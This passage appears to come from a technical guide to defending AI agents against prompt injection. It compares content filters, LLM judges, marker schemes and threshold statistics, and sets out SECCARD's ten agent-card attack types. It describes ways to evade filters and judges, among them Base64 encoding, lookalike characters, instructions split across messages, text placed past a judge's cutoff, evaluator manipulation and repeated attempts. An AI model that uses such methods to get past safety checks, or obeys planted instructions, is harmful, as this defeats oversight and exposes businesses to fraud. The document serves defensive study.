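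A sender's behaviour gives some further evidence of who it is, as it did with the false agents that only ever tried a marketplace's sign-in page. Pogorelec reports that Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days. About 82 per cent of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch. Cequence's figures don't include how often it blocked legitimate visitors.

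For a single message, the wholesaler can instead base the proof it demands on what the message asks for. Cequence sampled 281,627 visits by agents in October and found that in 85 per cent of them the agents were reading pages or comparing products. In about one in seven, they went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. Cequence recommends reserving extra verification for actions such as payments and changes of payee. The wholesaler could then accept an unsigned question about delivery times as usual but hold an unsigned notice of new bank details until it had better evidence.

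### Gatekeepers, privacy and small operators

Wider use of signatures could give a few large companies control over which agents can access websites. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and Cloudflare can verify signatures for the many websites whose traffic it handles. But the proposal doesn't require a central authority, because operators publish their own keys and any website can use them to verify signatures without a prior relationship or a third party. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish their own description of an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.

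This answers the technical part of the objection better than the commercial part. Meunier and Major deliberately leave open how a website decides which verified agents to trust. Most websites will not investigate thousands of unfamiliar operators, so they may well adopt a large intermediary's list. Visa's directory is already such a list. However, a wholesaler with fifty regular suppliers can keep its own list.

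Privacy is harder to protect because signing is meant to make an agent recognisable from one visit to the next. Meunier and Major accept that this reduces anonymity and suggest that agents use something else if they are to stay unidentified. To limit the harm to individuals, they recommend keys that represent a company or role instead of a person, and advise against signing information that would let others link a user's activities across sites.

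The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another individual draft, would let an agent reveal only some of the facts in a signed credential. The issuer signs a scrambled value, or hash, for each fact. The agent discloses the facts that the recipient needs, and the recipient checks that their hashes match the signed ones. A supplier's agent could show that it is allowed to send invoices without revealing its other permissions. If the agent used the same credential with two recipients, they could still recognise it and use it to track the agent.

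Meunier and Major think signatures would be an improvement for small operators. Agents now often prove who they are by connecting from known internet addresses, but a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to manage. Shared secrets are practical only for a few partnerships, because an operator has to agree on one with each website. A signature requires only a key pair and a place on the web to publish the public key, which a small company can afford.

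But that comparison is with other ways of identifying an agent, and many small businesses use none of them. If large customers began to refuse unsigned messages, a supplier that sends its invoices from an ordinary mailbox would have to buy new software or lose those customers. Meunier and Major state that their draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, but each website still decides for itself. The wholesaler could keep accepting ordinary messages from its smaller suppliers and ask for stronger proof only when one of them wants to change where its payments go.

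## Filtering what a message says

The wholesaler will keep receiving unsigned messages, and even a signed one can carry hostile text. Its software therefore must check each message's content before the agent reads it. A content filter extracts the text, converts the characters to a standard form, applies fixed rules and scores the text with a trained classifier. If doubt remains, the filter sends the message to an LLM judge, a separate language model that classifies it as safe, suspicious or malicious. The software then allows, quarantines or blocks the message. The faster steps run first to reduce the work left for the slower ones.

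Three widely documented systems each cover part of this sequence. LlamaFirewall is a set of open-source filters that Meta released in 2025 and uses in its own products. Prompt Shields is part of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Model Armor is a Google Cloud service that also works with models hosted elsewhere.

### Extracting and cleaning the text

A filter needs all the text that the model will receive, including comments and tiny letters that a person would not see. Model Armor extracts text from PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. It can also screen separate images, but not images embedded in a file, so it would miss an instruction in a picture pasted into a Word document. It also does not decode text written in Base64, a scheme that represents data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols.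 A capable model may still be able to read such text. The wholesaler's software could decode Base64 text before scanning, or quarantine any message that the filter could not fully examine.

Attackers also keep a phrase from matching a known pattern by replacing Latin letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, or by inserting invisible characters and extra spaces. Normalisation reverses these changes. The software should normalise a copy of the message, because converting every lookalike letter would garble a genuine message in Greek or Russian. It should also record any disguised characters it finds, since invisible characters in an invoice are suspicious in themselves.

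### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares a message with a pattern or a list. It might check for a phrase telling a model to ignore its instructions, or for a link to an address inside the company's own network. Nylas, which sells email software to developers, says that simple comparisons, such as checking a recipient against an approved list, take less than a millisecond. Instructions planted in a message cannot override the rule, because the rule does not interpret them.

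For the same reason, rules miss attacks that depend on meaning. A sentence that says a balance is overdue and gives an account number contains no suspicious phrase. The wholesaler would do better with a rule that flags any account number different from the one on file, since an attacker has to supply an account to receive the money however the request is worded.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each message a score, and the owner chooses the threshold above which the software acts. LlamaFirewall's classifier, PromptGuard 2, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both far smaller than the model that runs an agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller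 takes 19.3 milliseconds.

PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit tricks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or text that imitates the prompt's internal markers. Meta's first version was also meant to detect text that would divert an agent to a different goal, but it flagged too many harmless messages because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta compared the versions on English prompts, with each set to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The first version flagged 21.2 per cent of the hostile prompts, the larger PromptGuard 2 model flagged 97.5 per cent and the smaller one flagged 88.7 per cent.

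That test used jailbreak attempts, and the classifier did less well against instructions planted in tool results. On AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks with such attacks, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the larger classifier cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 7.5 per cent, so attacks still succeeded more than two-fifths as often as they did without it. All the attacks used one template, which presents its instruction as important, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles other wording.

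Classifiers built to catch harmful content in chats give limited protection against prompt injection. An instruction to upload a file can be dangerous without containing anything offensive. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on 20 attacks and a selection of tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The attacks succeeded 58.2 per cent of the time without a defence and about 44 per cent of the time with either classifier.

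Prompt Shields uses separate detectors for attacks typed by users and for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft lists fraud, malware, data theft and invented conversations among the document attacks that Prompt Shields detects. The service returns separate values for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the content, because owners can set it to annotate attacks without blocking them. Model Armor also has a mode that only logs what it finds. In its blocking mode, it returns a verdict, and the calling software has to stop the message.

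Model Armor also examines each prompt without the earlier conversation. A hostile supplier's agent could therefore split an instruction across several replies, none of which looks like an attack on its own.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the message and a description of what counts as an attack. It can consider meaning, so it may recognise a request that no pattern covers, such as a sentence that steers a choice without giving an order. But it takes seconds to run, and its verdict depends heavily on which model the owner chooses.

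AlignmentCheck, the judge in LlamaFirewall, examines the agent's behaviour instead of the incoming message. After each step, it compares the agent's latest action with the user's request and the steps so far. Using Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model, it detected over 83 per cent of hijacked runs on Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless ones. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate to 2.9 per cent. Combining it with PromptGuard 2 reduced that rate to 1.75 per cent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7 to 42.7 per cent.

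For the AgentDojo figures, Meta ran the filters over recordings of earlier runs and counted an attack as stopped if either filter raised an alarm at any point, so some alarms may have come after the harmful action. AlignmentCheck's instructions also tell the judge to accept an action that is related to the user's request, and to accept it when in doubt. This helps avoid false alarms, but the judge might accept a payment to the wrong account because it is closely related to a request to pay that supplier.

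The table compares the filters described so far with the judge in SECCARD, a filter for agent cards. Microsoft and Google Cloud do not give speeds in their guides to the two services.

| Filter | Input | Output | Speed | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Text, links and sender details | A match, or points towards a score | Under 1 ms for a simple lookup | Known phrases, hidden characters, forbidden addresses |
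| PromptGuard 2 | A passage of text | A score | 19 or 92 ms for 512 tokens | Explicit attempts to override instructions |
| Prompt Shields | User prompts, documents and tool results | Attack detected or not, filtered or not | Not given | Users' attacks and instructions hidden in documents |
| Model Armor | Prompts, responses, documents and some images | Findings at a chosen level of confidence | Not given | Injections, jailbreaks, malicious links, sensitive data |
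| AlignmentCheck | The user's goal, the agent's steps and its latest action | Misaligned or not, with an explanation | 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in two published examples | Actions that depart from the task |
| SECCARD's judge | Six fields of an agent card | Benign, suspicious or malicious | 1.1 to 16.9 seconds, depending on the model | Deceptive claims and planted instructions |

#### Why a judge should have no tools or memory

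The judge is a language model that reads hostile messages, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too. If the wholesaler asked its purchasing agent to vet its own incoming messages, the attack would already be in the prompt of a model that can make payments.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues make SECCARD's judge a separate model with no tools, memory or earlier conversation. A judge compromised by an injection could use tools to send data out or open a link to more hostile text. It could use memory to store a false rule that everything from a certain sender is safe, then apply that rule to later messages. If the judge has neither, an attacker can at most get a wrong verdict on one message.

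Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a successful injection against the judge is itself evidence of malicious intent. This evidence helps only if someone notices the injection, and a judge manipulated into answering "benign" gives the same verdict as one that found nothing wrong. The surrounding software can catch cruder failures by accepting only the permitted verdicts and treating any other answer as suspicious. It should also keep the judge's explanation away from the agent, because the explanation may quote the attacker's text.

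Meta takes a similar precaution with AlignmentCheck by withholding raw tool results from the judge. The judge still receives the agent's reasoning, which may repeat what the attacker wrote, so Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend scanning the reasoning with PromptGuard first.

### Allow, quarantine or block

After the filters run, the software can pass a safe message to the agent, reject a malicious one, and hold a suspicious one for a person to read. Microsoft suggests either blocking unsafe content or referring it to a human reviewer.

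Quarantine works only if the agent cannot open the message. A held email that stays in the inbox will reach the agent the next time somebody asks for a summary of unread mail. The owner must also decide what to do when filters disagree. Acting on the most severe verdict catches more attacks, but it also lets a single mistaken filter hold up an order.

### Marking untrusted text

Even after a message passes the filter, the software can mark it as untrusted before adding it to the prompt. Microsoft (2025) calls its version Spotlighting and uses it alongside detection by Prompt Shields and limits on the damage an attack can do.

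The simplest method is to put a marker before and after the message and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to analyse, never as instructions. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include a copy of it in the message, so that the text after it appears to be outside the markers. Software can prevent this by removing copies of the marker from the message or using a new random marker each time.

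Foundry's version of Spotlighting converts the whole document to Base64. The encoded text does not look like an ordinary instruction, and it cannot contain a plain-text marker. But encoding makes the document longer, which raises the cost and can push a large document over the model's input limit. Microsoft warns that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer for no apparent reason. The feature is in preview and off by default. Any filter that does not decode Base64, such as Model Armor, has to run before the conversion.

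Nguyen and colleagues tested markers that identified the source of each piece of text. On their selection of vulnerable tasks, the markers reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 25.7 per cent and helped all five models tested. They also made some models complete fewer tasks, with the share completed falling by 18.3 percentage points for Google's Gemma-3-12B and by 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

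Explicit warnings against following planted instructions worked better, leaving 14.3 per cent of attacks successful. Paraphrasing the incoming text worked less well and increased attack success on two of the models. The researchers chose these tasks because undefended agents often failed them, so reductions on ordinary work would probably be smaller. An owner should mark every outside message, since this takes little effort, but should still use the filter.

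### At the entrance or at every hop

The wholesaler can filter messages only when they arrive from outside, or also check text each time it passes between agents and tools. Microsoft Foundry can filter at four points: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft's proposed open standard for agent controls has five checkpoints: input, model, state, tool execution and output. agentgateway (2026), whose software routes agents' traffic, describes a Microsoft toolkit with eight, including the start and end of a session. TrueFoundry's gateway runs checks before and after every model call and tool call that passes through it.

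The best place to examine the sender's own words is where the message enters the system, before the mail agent's paraphrase removes the signs of an attack. The guardrail in Unit 42's tests on Amazon Bedrock screened messages at this point.

But an entrance filter doesn't check text that arrives by another route, such as a web page fetched halfway through a task, a tool description changed after approval, or a later reply from a supplier's agent. If the software treats each of these as a new entrance, it can filter the text before any model paraphrases it. Checks between the company's own agents then provide a second chance to catch what the filters missed.

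Checking everywhere is slow. GPT-5.5, the most accurate judge of altered cards in the SECCARD tests, took 4.4 seconds per card. That delay hardly matters for one incoming email, but it would add more than seven minutes to a task with 100 tool results. Each extra check might also block harmless work. A reasonable compromise is to run rules and a small classifier on all outside text as it arrives, and to use the judge only for new senders and steps with serious consequences. Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring a similar approach for AlignmentCheck, running checks only when the stakes are high.

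Other checks test what influenced an action instead of classifying text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentSentry* that screening content is not enough, because the same action can be a proper response to the user's request or the result of an injection. Each time a tool returns something, their system pauses and, without carrying anything out, works out the agent's next action again with a cleaned version of the outside text. If the original action no longer comes up, the outside text probably caused it. The system then removes the instructions from that text, keeps the useful facts and lets the agent continue.

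No attack succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation on AgentDojo, and the system wrongly flagged between 2 and 5 per cent of harmless cases. The message about the bank account would be harder to screen, because a payment to the new account depends on the supplier's message whether the notice is genuine or forged. The wholesaler therefore couldn't use that dependence to identify a forgery.

### SECCARD, a filter for agent cards

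An orchestrator reads an agent's card before exchanging any messages with the agent, so a filter that checks only messages would run too late to stop an attack in the card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD to check cards before an orchestrator's model reads them. They first divided attacks on cards into ten types.

| Aim | Attack type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Indirect injection | Plants explicit instructions for the orchestrator |
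| | Ranking manipulation | Uses unsupported figures or superlatives to make the agent look best |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Addresses the security check and asks for a harmless verdict |
| Misrepresent what the agent does | Skill deception | Advertises a skill that differs from what the agent really does |
| | Skill chaining | Lists harmless-looking skills that are dangerous in combination |
| | Out-of-context skills | Includes a skill that does not fit the agent's purpose, such as crypto transfers by a weather assistant |
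| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | Buries the hostile part in a large amount of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | Gives an address that leads somewhere other than it appears to |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves out fields or makes them contradict one another |

According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, eight of these apply directly to MCP tool descriptions, and the other two, URL pivot and metadata gaps, need some adaptation.

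#### Layers and scoring

Layer 1 checks that the card follows the A2A format and contains all eight required fields. It discards anything that fails, which mostly removes error pages and unrelated files.

Layer 2A applies fixed rules. It extracts text from every level of the card, converts lookalike characters, and looks for seven kinds of evidence: instruction-like wording, boastful claims, references to sensitive actions such as moving funds, suspicious links, hidden characters, excessive length, and skills that do not match the agent's description. It detects mismatched skills by measuring how much their wording overlaps with the description, giving rare words more weight.

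Each piece of evidence adds points, and the total determines the verdict:

- below 3 points, benign
- from 3 to 7 points, suspicious
- 8 points or more, malicious

One weak sign leaves a card benign, and one moderate sign or several weak ones make it suspicious. A critical sign, or several independent ones, makes it malicious.

Layer 2B, the LLM judge, receives the card's name, description, provider, web address, documentation link and skills, between markers that identify them as untrusted. SECCARD cuts this text off at 6 kilobytes, which was enough for more than 95 per cent of the real cards the researchers collected. An attacker could keep hostile text from reaching the judge by placing it after that point, although the rule on excessive length might still flag the card.

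The card with an instruction for other agents to recommend its product for cryptocurrency analysis shows why the researchers wanted both layers. Its wording resembled ordinary marketing, and the rules rated it only suspicious, but LLM judges detected the attempt to influence the choice of agent and rated it malicious. SECCARD has no fixed way of combining the two results, so each owner has to decide what to do with such a card.

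#### Three sets of cards

Two people independently labelled the 310 valid cards from the researchers' search of 36.1 million domains and agreed on 300. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the pair settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious. These labels describe only the text of the cards, because nobody tested how the agents behaved.

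Because there were so few hostile examples, the team also made its own. It picked 60 of the benign cards at random and altered each one in ten ways, one for each attack type. This produced 600 hostile cards, with 60 unaltered ones for comparison. For a third set, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 260 hostile cards from scratch, with the attacks disguised to different degrees. The researchers checked that these cards were in a valid format.

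#### How the nine judges did

The team gave nine models the same instructions. In the table, "caught" is the detection rate and "false alarms" is the share of benign cards flagged. The times are from the test on altered cards.

| Judge | Deployed cards: caught | Deployed cards: false alarms | Altered cards: caught | Untouched cards: false alarms | Synthetic cards: caught | Seconds per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
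| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% | 8.6 |
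| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 15.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 8.3 |

The last three are small open models that the team ran on its own workstation graphics card, so their times partly reflect that hardware.

GPT-5.5 was the best judge of both altered and synthetic cards. On the deployed cards, though, it misjudged whether a card was benign 17 times, missing 3 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and flagging 14 harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made only 7 such mistakes, missing 5 suspicious or malicious cards and flagging 2 harmless ones. An owner who looked only at that test might choose Gemini, but it missed nearly a third of the deliberate attacks. Mistral Nemo also did well on the deployed cards, catching 27 of the 28, but missed two thirds of the altered ones. A judge's results on cards now on the web are evidently a poor predictor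 of how it will handle a determined attacker.

The false-alarm rates also differ more than they should. The 60 untouched cards were randomly selected from the 282 benign ones, so each judge should have flagged roughly the same share of both. All nine judges flagged a smaller share of the 60. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 3 of them when about 16 were expected, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Until someone explains the difference, the higher rates from the full set of deployed cards are the safer basis for planning.

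GPT-5.5 was also often too severe. It detected 97 per cent of the altered cards but labelled only 76.2 per cent correctly. Given the scoring method, the other detected cards must be suspicious ones that it labelled malicious, about 125 out of 300. An owner who automatically blocks cards labelled malicious and reviews those labelled suspicious would therefore reject many that a person should have seen.

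#### Which attacks each judge missed

The judges had different weaknesses. The table gives the attack types that each missed most often, with the share missed.

| Judge | Most often missed in altered real cards | Most often missed in synthetic cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Context pollution 8%, URL pivot 7%, out-of-context skills 5% | Metadata gaps 33%, ranking manipulation 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Context pollution 27%, ranking manipulation 25%, skill deception 15% | Ranking manipulation 43%, context pollution 33%, skill deception 31% |
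| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Ranking manipulation 18%; skill deception, Unicode tricks and context pollution 12% each | Ranking manipulation 31%, evaluator manipulation 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ranking manipulation 35%, skill deception 25%, skill chaining 20% | Ranking manipulation 40%, context pollution 33%, evaluator manipulation 31% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ranking manipulation 48%, evaluator manipulation 23%, metadata gaps 22% | Ranking manipulation 69%; Unicode tricks, context pollution and metadata gaps 47% each |
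| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Metadata gaps 67%, context pollution 52%, ranking and evaluator manipulation 40% each | Context pollution and metadata gaps 60% each, Unicode tricks 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evaluator manipulation and context pollution 52% each, skill chaining and out-of-context skills 40% each | Context pollution 60%, skill deception and evaluator manipulation 43% each |
| Phi-4 | Ranking manipulation 83%, skill chaining 75%, skill deception 65% | Ranking manipulation and skill chaining 83% each, context pollution 67% |
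| Mistral Nemo | Skill deception 87%, out-of-context skills 82%, evaluator manipulation 80% | Metadata gaps 87%, ranking manipulation 83%, skill chaining and context pollution 80% each |

Most judges had trouble detecting ranking manipulation, probably because it is hard to distinguish from advertising. Explicit injection was much easier to detect, and six of the nine judges caught at least 97 per cent of it in altered cards. A judge that catches obvious planted instructions may therefore still miss a card that merely exaggerates.

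Evaluator manipulation tests whether an attack can persuade the judge itself to give a wrong verdict. GPT-5.5 missed 3 per cent of these attacks in altered cards and 11 per cent in synthetic ones, while Llama 3.1 missed about half of those in altered cards. Giving the judge no tools protects everything else from such an attack, but the verdict can still be wrong.

Some of these misses would not have harmed an owner who quarantines suspicious cards. In the altered and synthetic sets, the researchers counted a malicious card as caught only if the judge called it malicious, so a verdict of suspicious counted as a miss. The figures also describe the judge alone. Layer 2A has rules for Unicode tricks, context pollution, URL pivots and metadata gaps, and might have caught many of those cards. The synthetic set also has only 15 cards of each of these types, so GPT-5.5's 33 per cent for metadata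 gaps means five cards.

The tests measured whether a judge recognised hostile text, not whether that text would have fooled an orchestrator, so some of the missed cards might have had no effect. A benign card can also belong to an agent that behaves badly once it has the task, and SECCARD does not monitor agents after an orchestrator has chosen them. The 97 per cent detection rate is for a fixed set of cards, and nobody revised a card after learning that a judge had caught it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt in this way to future work.

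## Choosing the filter's threshold

In the SECCARD tests, GPT-5.5 caught 97 per cent of the altered agent cards and flagged 1.7 per cent of the untouched ones. A message filter with the same rates could still overwhelm its owner with false alarms, because nearly all incoming messages are harmless. Lowering a trained classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. An LLM judge that returns only a verdict gives its owner fewer settings to choose from, such as acting on "suspicious" or only on "malicious". A filter's operating point is its detection rate and false-positive rate at a given setting.

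### How many flags are real

Three measures describe how a filter performs:

- detection rate = hostile messages flagged ÷ all hostile messages
- false-positive rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- precision = hostile messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If *s* is the share of messages that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

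precision = (*s* × *d*) ÷ (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

Suppose a service screens 100,000 messages a day and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. At the rates GPT-5.5 achieved in a test on agent cards, the filter would catch 97 of the 100 hostile messages and miss 3. It would also flag 1.7 per cent of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 1,698. Only about 5 per cent of the flagged messages would be hostile, and a person who spent three minutes on each would need about 90 hours to review one day's flags. The figures are illustrative, since GPT-5.5 might do better or worse on messages than on agent cards.

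| Hostile messages | False-positive rate | Caught per day | Missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 97 | 3 | 1,698 | 5.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 9.7 | 0.3 | 1,700 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 97 | 3 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 8.8% |

Catching the last three attacks would raise precision in the first row only from 5.4 to 5.6 per cent. Reducing false positives matters far more, but precision would still depend on what share of messages are hostile, which the owner usually doesn't know.

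Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, made this calculation for a classifier they had trained. When one message in ten was hostile, 89.3 per cent of the messages it flagged were hostile. When one in a thousand was hostile, the figure was 7 per cent with the same classifier and threshold. Published tests mostly use a far higher proportion of attacks than an inbox would contain. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples in eleven evaluations.

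Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. When 2 per cent of sessions were under attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6 per cent. Precision ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 per cent when they varied only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks.

### One false alarm in 60 cards

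The 1.7 per cent in the example is itself uncertain, because it means that GPT-5.5 flagged one of 60 untouched cards. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For small counts, a common choice is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

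With *p* = 1/60 and *n* = 60, this comes to (0.0487 ± 0.0455) ÷ 1.064, or 0.3 to 8.9 per cent. On 99,900 harmless messages, that means about 300 to 8,850 false alarms a day, and a precision between 25 and 1 per cent.

The same judge flagged 5 per cent of the 282 benign cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected from the web. That rate lies inside the interval and would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day. To show that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, an owner needs to run it on about 3,000 harmless messages and get no false alarms. The sample should come from the owner's own mail, because the interval covers only sampling error, and the rate may be different for letters from suppliers than for agent cards.

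### Thresholds set on other people's text

That difference can be large. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on tool results from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of the harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold. Because one flag can stop a task and most tasks involve several results, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8 per cent of the tasks. The detector gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change.

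When Liu raised PIGuard's threshold until the detector flagged only 1 per cent of harmless text, it caught 2.1 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark whose material also appears in PIGuard's training data. A detector from Horizon-Labs, whose training data resembled agents' inputs, caught 82.2 per cent of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. A detector's false-positive rate on one of these two agent benchmarks generally predicted its false-positive rate on the other fairly well, but its detection rate on one did not predict its detection rate on the other.

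*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also evaluates detectors at low false-positive rates, because a filter with good overall accuracy may still block too much legitimate work. Liu's detection figures are slightly inflated because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts used to test it, whereas a filter's owner has to choose one before the messages arrive.

Filter vendors seldom publish false-positive rates from live traffic, so outside tests are often the best evidence available. Results for Meta's PromptGuard 2 differ widely. Liu found that neither of its two versions flagged more than 0.6 per cent of harmless tool results, while Shire and Kim found that the larger version flagged 15 per cent of harmless text about security and prompting. A wholesaler would probably see a rate closer to Liu's figure, and a security consultancy a rate closer to Shire and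 Kim's.

A high score is not a probability either. Shire and Kim's best classifier gave 32 per cent of the harmless security texts a score of 0.9 or more, so no reasonable threshold would have released them. The researchers trained it five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An owner who replaces or retrains a classifier therefore has to set the threshold again.

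### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose message fails can send another. If each attempt had an independent chance *m* of passing the filter, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. If the filter missed 3 per cent of attacks, the attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success in 23 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 100.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked message 22 times achieves nothing. New versions of one trick also tend to fail for the same reason. An average miss rate may not show this. Suppose half of all attackers use a technique that passes 6 per cent of the time and the other half use one that never passes. The average is still 3 per cent, but an attacker chosen at random has only a 38 per cent chance of success after 23 attempts.

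Tests on models, which face the same problem, show the effect. The table combines Anthropic's figures, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Gray Swan's figures, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and figures VentureBeat took from the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

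| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, but repetition still helped attackers a great deal. With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 57.1 per cent of cases by the 200th attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts would have a better chance than the first. The software should therefore not show a rejected sender the score or the reason.

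### Two filters that miss the same messages

If an owner adds a second filter, the share of attacks that pass both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second filter also misses. If each filter misses 3 per cent of attacks, multiplying the two rates to get 0.09 per cent is valid only if the filters' mistakes are unrelated.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose. Two LLM judges, versions of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 59 of them, or 10.5 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both have missed about 6 of the same actions. They both missed 29, so when one judge failed, the other failed about half the time. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent, but only 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 8 expected if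 their mistakes were unrelated.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent filters by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the filters' average miss rate (the geometric mean). The two judges count as 1.3 filters, and the rules with Opus count as 2.1. Judges from different companies overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same one. Some of the overlap may occur because certain actions are hard for any model to recognise, and Yang's estimates of this share range from 32 to 62 per cent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies defences against jailbreaks, also attributes much of the overlap to shared difficulty.

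For the wholesaler, this favours combining a classifier or judge with fixed rules over using two judges. The rules have to suit the material, though. Yang's rules missed 53 per cent on a group of cloud and infrastructure actions that they were not written for. Yang also tested proposed tool calls instead of incoming messages, and no attacker adapted to the filters, so someone who knew the rules could probably evade them more often. A second filter can also add false alarms. If the wholesaler acts on a flag from either filter, it can get as many false alarms as the two filters' separate totals combined.

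### The cost of each verdict

Whether it is cheapest to let a message through with a label, quarantine it or block it depends on *p*, the probability that the message is hostile, and on three costs. *H* is the expected harm if a hostile message reaches the agent, *R* is the cost of a review, including staff time and delay, and *B* is the business lost by blocking a harmless message. On average:

- letting the message through costs *p* × *H*
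- quarantining it costs *R*, if the reviewer always decides correctly
- blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *B*

Quarantine is therefore cheaper than letting the message through once *p* exceeds *R*/*H*, and blocking is cheaper than quarantine once *p* exceeds 1 − *R*/*B*. Between those two thresholds, a person should review the message. If a review costs more than the business at stake, quarantine is never worthwhile, and the owner should block once *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*).

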